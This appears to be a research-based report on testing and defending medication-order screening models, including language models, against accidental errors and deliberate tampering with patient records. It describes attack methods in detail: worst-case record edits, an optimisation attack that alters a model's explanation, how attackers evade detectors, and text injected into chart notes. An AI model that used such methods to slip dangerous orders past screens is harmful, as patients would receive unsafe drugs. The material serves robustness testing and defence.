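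### Moving a screen from Taiwan to Boston

Moving a screen to a new hospital can change the patients, codes and prescribing habits all at once. Chin, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the International Transferability of a Machine Learning Model*, tested a screen in another country. They trained the original model on 1.34 billion outpatient prescriptions from Taiwan, after excluding another 590 million that had missing or invalid codes or were written by doctors of traditional Chinese medicine.

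The model learns a score, Q, for how strongly each drug is associated with each diagnosis and with each other drug. By default, it counts a pair as related if Q is above 1. A prescription is "substantiated" if every drug on it is related to a diagnosis or another drug listed there, and the model flags any prescription that isn't. It doesn't use doses or laboratory results.

The team applied the model to general medicine clinics at two Boston hospitals, which meant converting the local drug codes twice. They also trained a local model on 607,572 Boston prescriptions and combined the two in a hybrid. When both models had learned the same pair, the hybrid used the Q value from the model that had seen it more often. Two physicians reviewed 600 prescriptions. After the team excluded four uncertain cases, 232 were unsubstantiated and 364 were substantiated. The table shows the results with the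 default threshold.

| Model | Recall | Precision | Good prescriptions passed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (Taiwan) | 88% | 68% | 74% | 79% |
| Local (Boston) | 81% | 67% | 75% | 77% |
| Hybrid | 76% | 84% | 91% | 85% |

Across all thresholds tested, accuracy was 75% to 79% for the original model, 76% to 78% for the local one and 79% to 85% for the hybrid. (The paper's abstract gives 78% as the original model's maximum, but its table shows 79%.) Accuracy was above 80% in earlier tests in five Taiwanese hospitals. Chin and colleagues conclude that the model transfers well and that local data improve it.

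The hybrid was more accurate than the original but had lower recall, at 56% to 79% compared with 82% to 92%. At the default threshold, it removed 62 false alarms but missed 27 problem prescriptions that the original had caught. Opioids were the most common type of drug among those 27. Chin and colleagues attribute the disagreements over opioids to different prescribing habits in the two countries. The hybrid may have learned from the Boston data not to flag local habits that the reviewers questioned.

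The sample also makes recall look better than it would be in practice. The team chose 300 prescriptions that the original model had flagged and 300 that it had passed. About 28 of the passed ones were unsubstantiated. If the model flagged 100 of every 1,000 ordinary prescriptions, it would find about 68 problems among those and miss about 84 among the other 900, a recall of 45%. The paper does not report how many prescriptions the model flags in normal use, but it warns that the sample may overstate performance.

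Many of these "problems" may be diagnoses missing from the record rather than wrong drugs. One flagged patient, a 76-year-old man, was taking seven drugs, but his visit listed only epilepsy and an abnormal gait. Three of the unexplained drugs were methotrexate, hydroxychloroquine and folic acid, which doctors often prescribe together for rheumatoid arthritis. He may well have had a condition that nobody coded that day. A hospital that records fewer diagnoses per visit would therefore see more flags even if its doctors prescribed in the same way.

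### Which is likelier, and which is worse?

Accidents are far more likely than attacks to alter an order screen's inputs. Outdated laboratory results caused incorrect alerts in the Seoul screen's pilot, while nobody seems to have documented a deliberate attack on a working order screen. Workarounds are common, though the available studies don't show how often they change a screen's output.

For a single order, a deliberate change is probably more dangerous than a random mistake. In the MedAttacker experiments, deliberately chosen changes to diagnosis codes flipped far more predictions than random ones did. A person who wants to get an order through can also change the field that matters and try again after a failure.

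Many accidents are systematic. If a faulty connection between two systems sent every child's weight in pounds, it would affect every weight-based check until someone noticed, whereas a false weight for one child affects only that child. Systematic accidents are therefore likely to cause more harm overall than attacks on individual patients. Deliberate manipulation could do as much damage if someone changed a component that all patients share, such as the rules, the guideline text or the training data. Few people can do that, but Practice Fusion did it with an alert that influenced doctors' prescriptions for years.

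## How should an order screen be tested for robustness?

An order screen needs two robustness tests. One checks that its answer stays the same when an edit to a medication order leaves the danger unchanged, and the other checks that its answer changes when an edit creates a new danger. Counting every changed answer as an error would penalise the screen for correctly reacting to a tenfold dose.

### Two tests

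A stability test starts with a dangerous order that the screen flags. The tester changes something irrelevant to the danger, for example by reordering the list of the patient's other drugs, and the flag must stay. A response test starts with a safe order that the screen passes. The tester makes it dangerous, for example by multiplying the dose by ten or adding an allergy to the record, and a flag must appear.

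Let x be an order together with the patient's record, and x′ the altered version. F is 1 if the screen flags the order, and y is 1 if the order really is a problem.

| Test | Before the change | After the change | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | y(x) = 1, F(x) = 1 | y(x′) = 1 | F(x′) = 1 |
| Response | y(x) = 0, F(x) = 0 | y(x′) = 1 | F(x′) = 1 |

The same limitation can help a screen do well on one test and make it fail the other. The model at CHU Sainte-Justine does not take doses as input, so rewriting a dose can never remove one of its flags, but a tenfold overdose can never trigger one.

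Language models need both tests. *Prompt-Induced Output Variability and Structured-Output Integrity in Local Open Large Language Models* warns that small changes in wording, order or tone may shift a model's recommendation even when the clinical facts stay the same, which would be a stability failure. An article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business points to a cause of response failures. Bayati, who worked on a language model that translates prescription instructions for pharmacies, says that training barely penalises a model for changing the single word "weekly" to "daily", an error that gives the patient seven times as much of the drug.

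*RxSafeBench (2025)*, a benchmark of simulated consultations, found that models struggled with contraindications and drug interactions, especially when the text implied a risk without stating it. A stability test can check for this weakness by replacing "allergic to penicillin" with a sentence saying that the patient's throat swelled after the last dose of penicillin. The screen should still flag the order, because the danger is the same.

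### The testing procedure

1. Write the threat model: who may change which inputs, by how much, knowing what, and to what end.
2. List the allowed changes for each field.
3. Have pharmacists confirm the correct answers.
4. Search for the allowed change that does the most damage, and try random changes as a control.
5. Report robust recall at a fixed number of alerts, by drug class and ward.
6. Repeat the test after every update.

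A threat model can be short. One might describe a staff member who can edit patients' notes and weights but can't place orders, who sees whether an alert appears, and who may change up to two entries to make it disappear. Another might have no attacker, only a faulty connection that drops laboratory results. The threat model keeps the test relevant to the hospital. For example, if prescribers can only pick drugs from a list, misspelled drug names are worth testing in a typed medication history but not in orders.

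The table gives examples of allowed changes. Each hospital would need its own list, limited to entries that its software accepts.

| Part of the input | Same danger: the flag must stay | New danger: a flag must appear |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | Brand name instead of generic name | A drug with a similar name that is unsafe for this patient |
| Dose | 500 mg instead of 0.5 g | Ten times the dose |
| Frequency | "Every 12 hours" instead of "twice a day" | Daily instead of weekly |
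| Other drugs | The same list in a different order | A drug that interacts dangerously with the one ordered |
| Laboratory results | Creatinine of 177 µmol/L instead of 2.0 mg/dL | Kidney function too poor for the dose |
| Allergies | The reaction described in words | A new allergy to the ordered drug |
| Notes | A remark about visiting hours | A positive pregnancy test |

Text that tells a language model what to report also belongs in the stability test, because it does nothing to make the order safer.

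False data need a separate rule. If a false creatinine value hides kidney disease, the missing alert should count as a model error only if something else in the record shows the disease. A result from last week showing poor kidney function would be enough, because a pharmacist would query the difference.

#### Confirming the correct answers

Pharmacists should judge the altered orders without seeing the screen's output, and they should answer a precise question. "Would you contact the prescriber about this order?" suits a safety test better than the question used at CHU Sainte-Justine, which was whether the order was typical. Two pharmacists can answer independently, with a third to settle disagreements, and the hospital can report results with and without the disputed orders.

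Pharmacists can't check every altered order because there are too many. With 12 allowed changes and up to three used at once, each order has 12 + 66 + 220 = 298 altered versions, which makes 49,468 for 166 orders. It is more practical for pharmacists to approve each type of change in advance, and then check every altered order that the screen did not flag. An unflagged order doesn't count against the screen if the change removed the danger.

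#### Searching for the worst change

A small network can process all 49,468 versions quickly. If the list of changes is much longer, the search can start with the single change that lowers the score most and add others to it, though this may miss a damaging combination. Random changes serve only as a control, because testing with them alone would have made the models in the diagnosis-code experiments look almost perfectly stable.

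Language models can give different answers to the same input, which complicates testing. Suppose a model misses a dangerous order 2% of the time by chance. If the tester runs 298 altered versions once each, the probability of at least one miss is 1 − 0.98²⁹⁸, or 99.8%, even if none of the changes has any effect. The tester should therefore rerun the most damaging version several times and compare its miss rate with that of the original. The hospital should also report the chance misses, because an attacker who can resubmit an order until it passes could exploit them.

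#### Fixing the number of alerts

A screen that flags every order passes both tests but is useless. To rule this out, the tester sets the threshold so that the screen raises an agreed number of alerts on unaltered orders, and keeps that threshold throughout the test. At CHU Sainte-Justine, the screen flagged 470 of 12,471 orders, or about 38 per 1,000. A supplier that lowered the threshold to produce 80 alerts per 1,000 would probably report better robust recall without making the model more stable.

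Testers should report response results separately for each type of danger. If a test had equal numbers of eight types, a screen that caught every case of seven types and none of the eighth would average 87.5%, and the average alone would not show that it missed one type entirely.

#### Repeating the test

If a model is retrained monthly, as at CHU Sainte-Justine, a yearly test would examine only one version in 12. Changes to the rules, the drug list or a supplier's language model can also alter the results. A hospital could rerun the automated part of the test after each retraining or other change, and ask pharmacists to review only the test orders that newly escape the screen. Some test orders should stay hidden from the people who build the screen, who might otherwise fit it to the test.

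### A worked example

For example, the screen tested by Hogue and colleagues caught 166 of 631 atypical orders. Suppose a search over the allowed changes found some that let 40 of those 166 escape. The 40 is invented, because nobody has published such a test of this screen.

| | Unaltered orders | After the worst allowed change (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Atypical orders flagged | 166 | 126 |
| Atypical orders missed | 465 | 505 |
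| False alarms | 304 | 304 |
| Recall | 26.3% | 20.0% |
| Precision | 35.3% | 29.3% |

The escape rate is 40 of 166, or 24%. Robust recall follows from it:

robust recall = recall × (1 − escape rate) = 26.3% × (1 − 0.241) = 20.0%

The tester only has to attack the 166 orders that the screen caught, since the other 465 already get past it. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* describes a robustness audit of medical language models that works in the same order. The audit first tests each model on the original examination questions, then attacks only those the model answered correctly.

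The hospital should report both the escape rate and robust recall. A screen that caught only ten of the 631 atypical orders, and still caught all ten in the robustness test, would have an escape rate of zero but a robust recall of 1.6%.

With 166 orders, the results are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval is about 18% to 31% for the escape rate and about 17% to 23% for robust recall. Even if none of the 166 orders escaped, the true escape rate could still be as high as 1.8%, because at that rate a sample of 166 would contain no escapes about 5% of the time.

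The uncertainty is much greater for single wards. The screen's performance varied widely between wards, so one figure for the whole hospital would be misleading. But neonatal intensive care, where it did worst, contributed only 410 orders. If none of a ward's ten caught orders escaped, its true escape rate could still be as high as 26%. Ruling out a rate above 5% takes 59 caught orders with no escapes, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299. Small wards would have to collect cases for months or use invented ones.

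These intervals also assume that the orders are independent. Several orders for one patient, or from the same template, may all escape the screen for the same reason, which would make the real uncertainty larger.

Robust recall is the share of atypical orders that the screen still flags when someone is trying to get them past it. If people manipulated only one in 100 atypical orders, the screen's overall recall would fall from 26.3% to 26.2%, a drop too small for anyone to notice. The hospital therefore can't estimate robust recall from its ordinary statistics.

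The example measures how well the screen detects unusual orders, because the pharmacists rated how unusual each order was. Some unusual orders are right for the patient and some common ones are dangerous, so a hospital that wants to know how many dangerous orders could get past the screen needs new ratings of whether orders are dangerous.

### What the hospital order-entry test measures

Thousands of US hospitals already take something close to a response test. The Leapfrog Group, an organisation that rates hospitals, runs a simulation in which staff enter invented patients and orders into their own ordering system and record the warnings. Experts on drug injuries and ordering software wrote the cases, according to *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems*. Early results were poor. InformationWeek's *CPOE Systems Fail Leapfrog Test* reported that the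 systems of 214 hospitals, tested between 2008 and 2010, missed half of the routine errors and a third of the potentially fatal ones. (CPOE stands for computerized physician order entry.)

The Leapfrog Group's *CPOE Evaluation Tool (V5.2) User Instructions* (2025) describe the current procedure for adult hospitals.

1. Staff enter between nine and 13 test patients, with their ages, diagnoses, allergies and laboratory results, into the live system or an exact copy.
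2. A clinician who regularly prescribes at the hospital enters and signs each test order, writes down any warning, and cancels the order before moving on to the next.
3. The hospital submits its answers and receives a score immediately.

Seven of the eight categories contain orders that could seriously harm a patient, such as a tenfold overdose of the heart drug digoxin or the wrong type of beta-blocker for a patient with asthma. The eighth contains harmless combinations that should not trigger a warning. The test also includes orders that no system should question, and a hospital that reports warnings for them does not get a valid score.

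Several of these rules would suit a robustness test. Hospitals that show fewer warnings to some staff must test the weakest setting. The prescriber can't be a pharmacist or a member of the informatics team, who might enter orders in an unusual way. Some orders test whether the software recognises a brand-name drug and its generic equivalent as duplicates, which requires it to handle synonyms.

The passing mark in Leapfrog Group's *Factsheet* (2026) is lenient, because a system needs to warn prescribers about only 60% of the common, serious errors in the test. To meet the standard, a hospital must also enter at least 85% of inpatient medication orders electronically.

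The test also does not count warnings that go directly to a pharmacist, so screens like the one at CHU Sainte-Justine, which shows its predictions to pharmacists, would add nothing to the score. Because each order is fixed, the test can show that a system catches a tenfold overdose of digoxin, but not whether it would still catch the overdose after a harmless change to the record.

The results do show why a hospital should test its own installation. In *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product*, Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026) studied Medi-Span, a commercial database of drug rules that many hospitals connect to their ordering systems. They ran one hospital's 2018 version of the test on Medi-Span with every alert switched on, and compared the score with the scores of hospitals that used the product.

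| Category | Medi-Span, all alerts on | Hospital average, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 100% | 96.6% |
| Single dose | 100% | 80.6% |
| Drug interaction | 100% | 78.0% |
| Diagnosis | 100% | 36.1% |
| Age | 100% | 22% |
| Route | 50% | 95.3% |
| Overall | 94% | 65.7% |

(The table omits two categories. The overall scores leave out laboratory and monitoring alerts, which the team could not test outside a hospital.)

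Individual hospitals scored between 24.2% and 100% overall. EHR supplier explained only about 0.1% of the variation, so most of it probably came from how each hospital had set up its alerts. On the later 2024 test, scores ranged from 26% to 89% even within one group of 16 hospitals that all used the same EHR and drug database. A supplier's own test result is therefore weak evidence of how well a particular hospital's screen works.

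But the 94% isn't a realistic target, because switching on every alert would give prescribers far more warnings, which the comparison doesn't count. Two of the five researchers also work for the company that sells Medi-Span, although the finding that Medi-Span failed half of the route orders is unfavourable to the company.

How well the score predicts harm is less clear. Co and colleagues cite a study by Leung and colleagues in which each 5% increase in the score was associated with 43% fewer preventable drug injuries. Five such increases in a row would imply about 94% fewer injuries, which is hard to believe. Hospitals with high scores are probably more careful in other ways too.

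The Leapfrog Group gives each hospital a slightly different set of test orders to stop hospitals from learning the answers. Co and colleagues recommend that hospitals test AI ordering tools in a similar way at least once a year, and perhaps more often, because their performance can drift as local data change.

### Testing language models on the same kinds of order

*A Three-Tier Operational Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models*, a June 2026 preprint, introduces PsiBench, which applies this approach to language models. Experts whose work underlies the annual hospital test wrote its 492 scenarios. The model should raise an alert in 311 of them and not in the other 181. In April 2026, the team ran each of 40 models from ten companies three times on every scenario.

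The scenarios fall into three tiers, each of which measures something different.

- Discrimination: 50 potentially fatal orders and 48 "deception" scenarios that call for no alert.
- Operational: 261 other serious problems and 133 safe orders, including 41 that test for excessive alerts.
- Attribution: whether the model gives the right reason for an alert. This tier has 311 scenarios, which matches the number of dangerous orders in the other two tiers, so it seems to reuse them even though the preprint describes the tiers as non-overlapping.

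Across all scenarios, the models' recall ranged from 81.4% to 100%. Their specificity, the share of safe orders they passed, ranged from 6.1% to 81.8%. OpenAI's o4-mini had the best F1 score, 92.3%.

The F1 scores make the models look better than they are. A program that raised an alert for every scenario would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 63.2% (311 of 492), for an F1 score of 77.5%. The weakest of the 40 models scored 78.5%. Three models caught every dangerous order but passed fewer than a quarter of the safe ones, and the preprint describes them as indistinguishable from a program that always raises an alert.

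Even the model with the best specificity would raise many false alarms on a ward, because most orders are fine. At CHU Sainte-Justine, pharmacists rated 11,840 orders as typical. A model with a specificity of 81.8% would flag about 2,155 of them, seven times as many as the hospital's own screen did. If it also caught all 631 atypical orders, its precision would be only 23%. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because some of the safe scenarios in PsiBench are meant to provoke false alarms, and ordinary orders should be easier to recognize as safe.

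PsiBench measures accuracy on fixed scenarios. Its reported 59,040 evaluations equal 492 scenarios times 40 models times three runs, so none are left for altered versions of the scenarios. But the scenarios would be a good starting point for a stability test, since experts have already settled the correct answers.

Other medical benchmarks have the same gap. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assessed 53 benchmarks for medical language models against 46 criteria and found that the benchmarks systematically neglected to test whether models are robust and whether they recognise their own uncertainty.

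### How realistic should the altered cases be?

Many robustness tests of medical language models use inputs that are implausible in ordinary care. In *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 robustness studies from January 2023 to September 2025. They judged that a practising clinician could plausibly have put the test questions or tasks to the model in 11 studies (33%) but not in 19, and the other three were mixed.

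Fifteen of the 19 implausible studies relied on deception, for example by hiding instructions in an image or asking a model to explain why a wrong answer was right. Three used input that no clinical process would produce, such as artificial blanks in place of medical terms. One swapped a basic attribute of the patient, such as sex. Involving medical experts did not guarantee realism. Experts in the relevant field took part in 19 of the 33 studies, but only eight of those studies were plausible.

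The rules Chang and colleagues used to classify studies can help testers list the allowed changes. A missing test result is plausible if the record says "not available", but not if someone has replaced the number with a computer program's marker. Wrong information is plausible if it could come from a patient's poor memory or a mistake at handover.

The review's emphasis on intent fits order screens less well. It classes the study by Omar and colleagues, which put one invented detail into each patient case, as implausible because the detail was meant to deceive the models. An order screen receives only the record, so a creatinine of 1.4 is the same input whether a clerk mistyped it or a thief lowered it on purpose. It makes more sense to ask whether anyone in the threat model could have produced the record.

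A hospital can still use the distinction by reporting one robust recall for changes that could arise in everyday work and another that also includes changes only a dishonest person would make. The first is more relevant to daily safety, and the second to whether the screen can approve orders by itself. Chang and colleagues likewise want researchers to use both kinds of test. They conclude that the current evidence is not enough to predict how language models would behave once built into clinical systems, partly because nearly all the studies tested single, isolated prompts.

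### Has anyone tested an order screen in use?

None of these studies is an adversarial test of an order screen in use. The hospital simulation uses working systems but doesn't include a search for damaging changes. The robustness studies include one, but they use examination questions, invented consultations or research datasets. None of the 33 studies in the review by Chang and colleagues appears to test a working order screen. Mindgard's attack on Doctronic's public chatbot came closest, but Doctronic says its prescription renewals run on a different system.

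Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025) used real primary care records from Britain's National Health Service to evaluate a language model that reviews medication safety. They believe this was the first such evaluation. Real records make the results more relevant to patients, but testing a model on them is different from searching for the worst allowed change.

An adversarial test of a working screen may still exist. Chang and colleagues covered only language models, and suppliers and hospitals have little reason to publish ways to get orders past their own software. Hospitals cannot simply adapt the order-entry simulation, because the Leapfrog Group lets them use its patients and orders only for the annual survey unless they get written permission. Most would therefore have to write their own cases.

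## Which defences work, and does a pharmacist catch what the model misses?

Adversarial training and attack detectors can undo much of the damage from the attacks they were designed to stop, but they often do worse against others. Neither can correct a false patient weight or laboratory result, so an order screen also needs safeguards outside the model. Pharmacists make good use of correct alerts and dismiss many false ones. There is much less evidence that they catch the problems a screen misses, and someone trying to get an order past the screen would depend on those misses.

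### Adversarial training

Adversarial training minimises a model's average loss on inputs altered by the worst change the designer permits. For images, an attack such as PGD can only approximate that change, but for a medication order with a few hundred possible changes, software can find it exactly by trying them all. The designer would first have to exclude every change that creates a new danger, because otherwise the training would teach the screen to treat a tenfold overdose like the normal dose.

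In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Deep Learning Models for Oncologic Images*, Joel, Umrao and colleagues (2021) measured how much this training helps with cancer images from computed tomography (CT), mammography and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI).

| | CT | Mammogram | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on unaltered images | 75.4% | 76.4% | 93.6% |
| Largest fall under attack (percentage points) | 49.8 | 52.9 | 87.3 |
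| Largest recovery after adversarial training (percentage points) | 42.9 | 35.7 | 73.2 |

The CT model's accuracy fell as low as 25.6% under attack, and adding the largest recovery from training brings it to 68.5%. The same calculation gives 59.2% for mammograms and 79.5% for MRI. These figures are upper limits on accuracy under the most damaging attack, because the largest recovery may have come against a weaker one, and Joel and colleagues report that the training was less successful against stronger attacks. Even at these limits, the models were 7 to 17 points less accurate than on unaltered images.

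Adversarial training can also lower accuracy on unaltered inputs. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* concludes that it rarely restores a model's original performance and often trades accuracy for robustness. An X-ray study, *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training*, found almost no loss, but it used large datasets and gave the network separate normalisation layers for unaltered and attacked images. These layers rescale values inside the network using the average and spread of the current batch, so mixing the two kinds of image can distort the rescaling for both. The loss can sometimes be avoided, but a hospital with few recorded problem orders can't count on the same result.

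Even a small loss of accuracy would matter when screening orders because most orders are fine. At CHU Sainte-Justine, where pharmacists rated 11,840 orders as typical, wrongly flagging one more in every hundred would add 118 false alarms to the existing 304. Training on attacked examples also takes longer, because a 20-step attack requires about 21 gradient calculations per example instead of one. This adds little computing time for a small network but a lot for a language model.

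Adversarial training can't correct false data, such as the lowered creatinine in the earlier example. It doesn't help against poisoned labels either, because the model learns the false answers along with the true ones.

### Detecting altered inputs

A detector is a second model that looks for signs of tampering before anyone uses the first model's answer. Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, trained five detectors on the same three kinds of cancer image. When the attack changed each pixel's brightness by at most 0.004, about one level on the usual 256-level scale, the best detector was 100% accurate on CT scans and mammograms and 90% accurate on MRI scans. The weakest detector overall, a random forest, was between 67% and 91% accurate. Smaller changes were harder to detect, but they also fooled the classifiers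 less often.

The team then compared detection with adversarial training on equal numbers of clean and attacked images.

| Accuracy | CT | Mammogram | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 50.6% | 50.2% | 50.0% |
| Adversarial training | 75.8% | 66.6% | 87.9% |
| Detection | 75.6% | 76.4% | 74.1% |
| Both | 77.6% | 70.4% | 80.0% |

The results for detection look better than they should. The team removed every image that the detector marked as attacked and scored the classifier only on the rest, counting wrongly removed clean images as errors, whereas the model with adversarial training alone had to classify the attacked images too. In a hospital, someone would have to deal with the removed cases, which would mean extra work for pharmacists.

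Health records are harder to protect. Watson and Al Moubayed built a detector that uses SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the model's inputs. An input's SHAP value is the average change in the prediction when that input is added, taken over every order in which the inputs could be added. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk with no information, 30% from creatinine alone, 14% from weight alone and 40% from both. Creatinine adds 20 points if it comes first and 26 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 23 points. Weight's SHAP value is 7 points, and the two values add up to the full rise from 10% to 40%.

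An attack that changes a few inputs tends to shift their SHAP values. Some versions of the detector are classifiers trained on the SHAP values of both genuine and attacked examples. Others use an autoencoder trained to reconstruct only genuine SHAP values, so a poor reconstruction suggests tampering. The table shows the accuracy of three versions.

| Version | MIMIC-III records | Second set of records | X-rays, same attack as in training | X-rays, different attack |
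|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier | 77% | 81% | 99–100% | 46–58% |
| Convolutional classifier | Not tested | Not tested | 100% | 55–65% |
| Variational autoencoder | 66% | 53% | 85–88% | 86–88% |

The paper's headline figures, 77% for health records and 88% for X-rays, come from different versions of its detector. The classifier scored 77% on records but failed on X-rays when the attack changed. The autoencoder still worked on X-rays when the attack changed but was much weaker on records. All the altered records came from one method, the Longitudinal Adversarial Attack, which changes few entries. The claim that the detector works on new attacks without retraining is therefore supported only for X-rays.

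A detector with 77% accuracy would also raise so many false alarms that few pharmacists would keep reading its warnings. If ten of 10,000 records were altered, and the detector were right 77% of the time for both altered and genuine records, it would catch about eight of the altered records and wrongly flag about 2,300 genuine ones.

### Attacks on the explanation

An attacker may be able to change a model's explanation without changing its answer. Suppose an order screen flags a dose because the patient has poor kidney function. If an attacker alters the record so that the alert lists the patient's age as the reason instead, the pharmacist still sees the alert but has a worse reason to act on it.

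Razmi, Lou and colleagues, in *Interpretation Attacks and Defenses on Predictive Models using Electronic Health Records*, attacked the explanations of RETAIN, a network that predicts an outcome and scores the importance of each value in the record. They used it to predict deaths in MIMIC-III. With X for the original record and X′ for the altered one, the attack minimises

α · ‖Φ(X′) − ω‖ + γ · ‖X′ − X‖₁ + β · P(X′)

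Φ(X′) is the explanation of the altered record, ω is the explanation the attacker wants, and P is a penalty that applies if the prediction changes. The other symbols set the weight of each term.

1. Choose a target explanation, such as that of another patient.
2. Change the record in small steps that reduce the total.
3. If the prediction flips, halve α and double β until it flips back, then continue.
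4. Of the versions with the original prediction, keep the one whose explanation is closest to the target.

Razmi and colleagues' attack changed few values, mostly recent ones, but changed them considerably. RADAR, a detector that checks for unusual records and unusual outputs, caught every conventional adversarial example against RETAIN but far fewer of the examples from this attack. The team had planned for such checks, and one variant of the attack keeps the model's confidence high so that the output looks normal.

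They did not test the SHAP detector, so their results do not show that it would fail. But the detector relies on explanations looking unusual after an attack, and an attacker who can choose the explanation might make it look ordinary. Watson and Al Moubayed left attacks of this kind to future work.

As a defence, Razmi and colleagues trained an autoencoder on clean records. It rebuilds each new record, and RETAIN then produces its explanation from the rebuilt version. Since the autoencoder has learned what typical records look like, it tends to smooth out a few sudden changes. On 100 records, it restored the explanations better than SmoothGrad, which averages explanations over many noisy copies of the input.

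The autoencoder could be risky in an order screen, because real deterioration can also appear as a few sudden changes. If a patient's creatinine doubles overnight, the autoencoder could smooth out the rise and hide the reason to reduce a dose. The paper measures how well the autoencoder restores explanations but not how often it removes genuine clinical changes. It also reports no attack designed to get past the autoencoder.

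### Why testers should assume that the attacker knows the defence

A test that reuses old attacks shows only that the defence stops those attacks. An attacker who knows about a detector will look for a change that fools both the screen F and the detector D:

F(x + δ) = 0 and D(x + δ) = 0

Suppose a dangerous order has five altered versions that fool the screen, and the detector misses each with a probability of 23%, independently of the others. An attacker who picks a version at random gets past the detector 23% of the time. An attacker who can try all five against a copy of the detector finds at least one that gets through 73% of the time (1 − 0.77⁵). This figure would be lower if the detector tended to miss either all versions of an order or none, but a test with one version per order can't show whether it does.

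An attacker can learn about a defence without seeing its source code. A supplier may describe it in a manual, and a staff member can see which orders trigger an alert. A hospital can make attacks harder by limiting repeated attempts and keeping its settings private, but if the defence works only while it stays secret, one careless employee could make it useless.

Testers of an order screen should search for the worst change with every defence switched on, and count an escape when no part of the system flags it.

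### Safeguards outside the model

Some safeguards work even if an attacker fully controls the model's answer. The argument for them is based mostly on how they work, because hardly anyone has tested them against a determined attacker.

| Safeguard | What it stops | What it does not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dose limit that no score can override | A gross overdose, even if the notes, training data or model are compromised | A usual dose that is wrong for this patient; a dangerous combination |
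| Independent second check | A weakness that only one of the checks has | A false value that both checks use |
| Logged and verified weights and laboratory results | A value that conflicts with another measurement | A false first entry; a false diagnosis or note |
| Separation of instructions from chart text | Many injected instructions | False facts in the chart |
| No authority to approve orders | Release of a drug on the model's word alone | A problem that the pharmacist also misses |

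A fixed dose limit has to be high enough to allow legitimate treatment, so it misses some overdoses. For the earlier patient with weak kidneys, a limit of 200 mg per dose would block an order for 1,000 mg but allow one for 100 mg, which is already too much for him. A limit per kilogram is more precise, but it depends on the recorded weight being correct. Hospitals could use both limits and require a second signature for the rare patient who needs a higher dose.

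Two checks help most when they use different data. If each misses 10% of dangerous orders for unrelated reasons, only 1% get past both. But if both calculate the dose from the same false weight, the second check adds no protection against that error, even if another company made it. Two language models that rely on the same note have the same problem.

Verification is the only one of these safeguards that deals directly with false measurements. In the earlier example, someone recorded a 54 kg man as weighing 119 kg, an error that comparing the entry with his last weight would expose. A creatinine of 1.4 instead of 2.0 is harder to spot because his kidneys may have recovered, so software should check the value against the laboratory's own record before anyone relies on it. Investigators can use a log to find out who changed a value, and keeping one may deter insiders, but it doesn't correct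 the order. Verification also requires extra checking whenever a patient's condition really has changed.

Marking chart text as data doesn't guarantee that a language model will ignore commands in it, so it is safer to limit what the text can affect. A hospital can pair the model with rules that use only structured data and, as in the Seoul screen, let the model add flags but never cancel one. Changes to the notes then can't lower the screen's recall below that of the rules alone, but a truthful note can't cancel a flag either. If a patient has a new blood clot that justifies a higher dose, the pharmacist will have to dismiss the alert.

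The reference material also needs protection. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks up the official drug leaflet by its exact drug code and adds the relevant parts to the model's input. With these leaflets, the share of prescriptions for which the model made a false claim fell from 19.7% to 4.7%. If the software can't find a drug, it sends the prescription to a pharmacist. Looking up leaflets by code should also make it harder for misleading text to change which leaflet the model receives, though the study did not test this. Anyone who edited a leaflet entry could still affect every order for that drug.

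Doctronic says it limits its software's authority by not letting it change doses. The equivalent for an order screen is to have a pharmacist check every order, whether or not the screen flags it. How much protection this gives depends on what the pharmacist does when the screen is wrong.

### How pharmacists respond to wrong advice

*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pharmacists were deliberately given some wrong AI advice. Thirty US pharmacists compared photographs of dispensed pills with reference images and accepted or rejected each one. Each pharmacist did 100 comparisons with AI advice and 100 without. Half saw only the advice and whether features such as colour and shape matched. The others also saw a chart of the model's uncertainty.

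| Correct decisions | No AI | Advice only | Advice with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong pill, AI says reject | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong pill, AI says accept | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right pill, AI says accept | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right pill, AI says reject | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

(The figures without AI are for all wrong pills and all right pills, so each appears twice.)

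Correct AI advice helped pharmacists catch wrong pills. When the AI accepted a wrong pill, most pharmacists still rejected it, so they weren't simply following the advice. They rejected 76.7% of these pills without the uncertainty chart and 83.3% with it, but each pharmacist saw only two such cases, so the rates correspond to 23 and 25 correct decisions out of 30. A difference of two decisions is weak evidence that the chart protects against missed errors.

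An attacker could make the AI miss wrong pills more often. In the trial, it missed two of 24. At that rate, pharmacists with the simpler advice would let about 9% of wrong pills through, compared with 19% without AI. If an attacker made the AI accept every wrong pill and pharmacists kept responding in the same way, they would let 23% through. The AI would then no longer help, although the pharmacists would still stop most of the errors.

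Checking medication orders is probably harder than this task. The pharmacists had both photographs and could verify the answer in seconds. To find a wrong dose, they may need to know the patient's weight, kidney function and other drugs, and some of that data could be what misled the screening model.

In a study closer to order screening, Liu and colleagues had two pharmacists with one to two years' experience review 213 past outpatient prescriptions from a teaching hospital. For each prescription, one pharmacist worked with a language model's output and the other without it. Senior pharmacists had judged 62 of the prescriptions inappropriate.

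| | Inappropriate prescriptions found | Appropriate prescriptions passed |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist alone | 34 of 62 (55%) | 142 of 151 (94%) |
| Model alone | 62 of 62 (100%) | 136 of 151 (90%) |
| Pharmacist with model | 61 of 62 (98%) | 146 of 151 (97%) |

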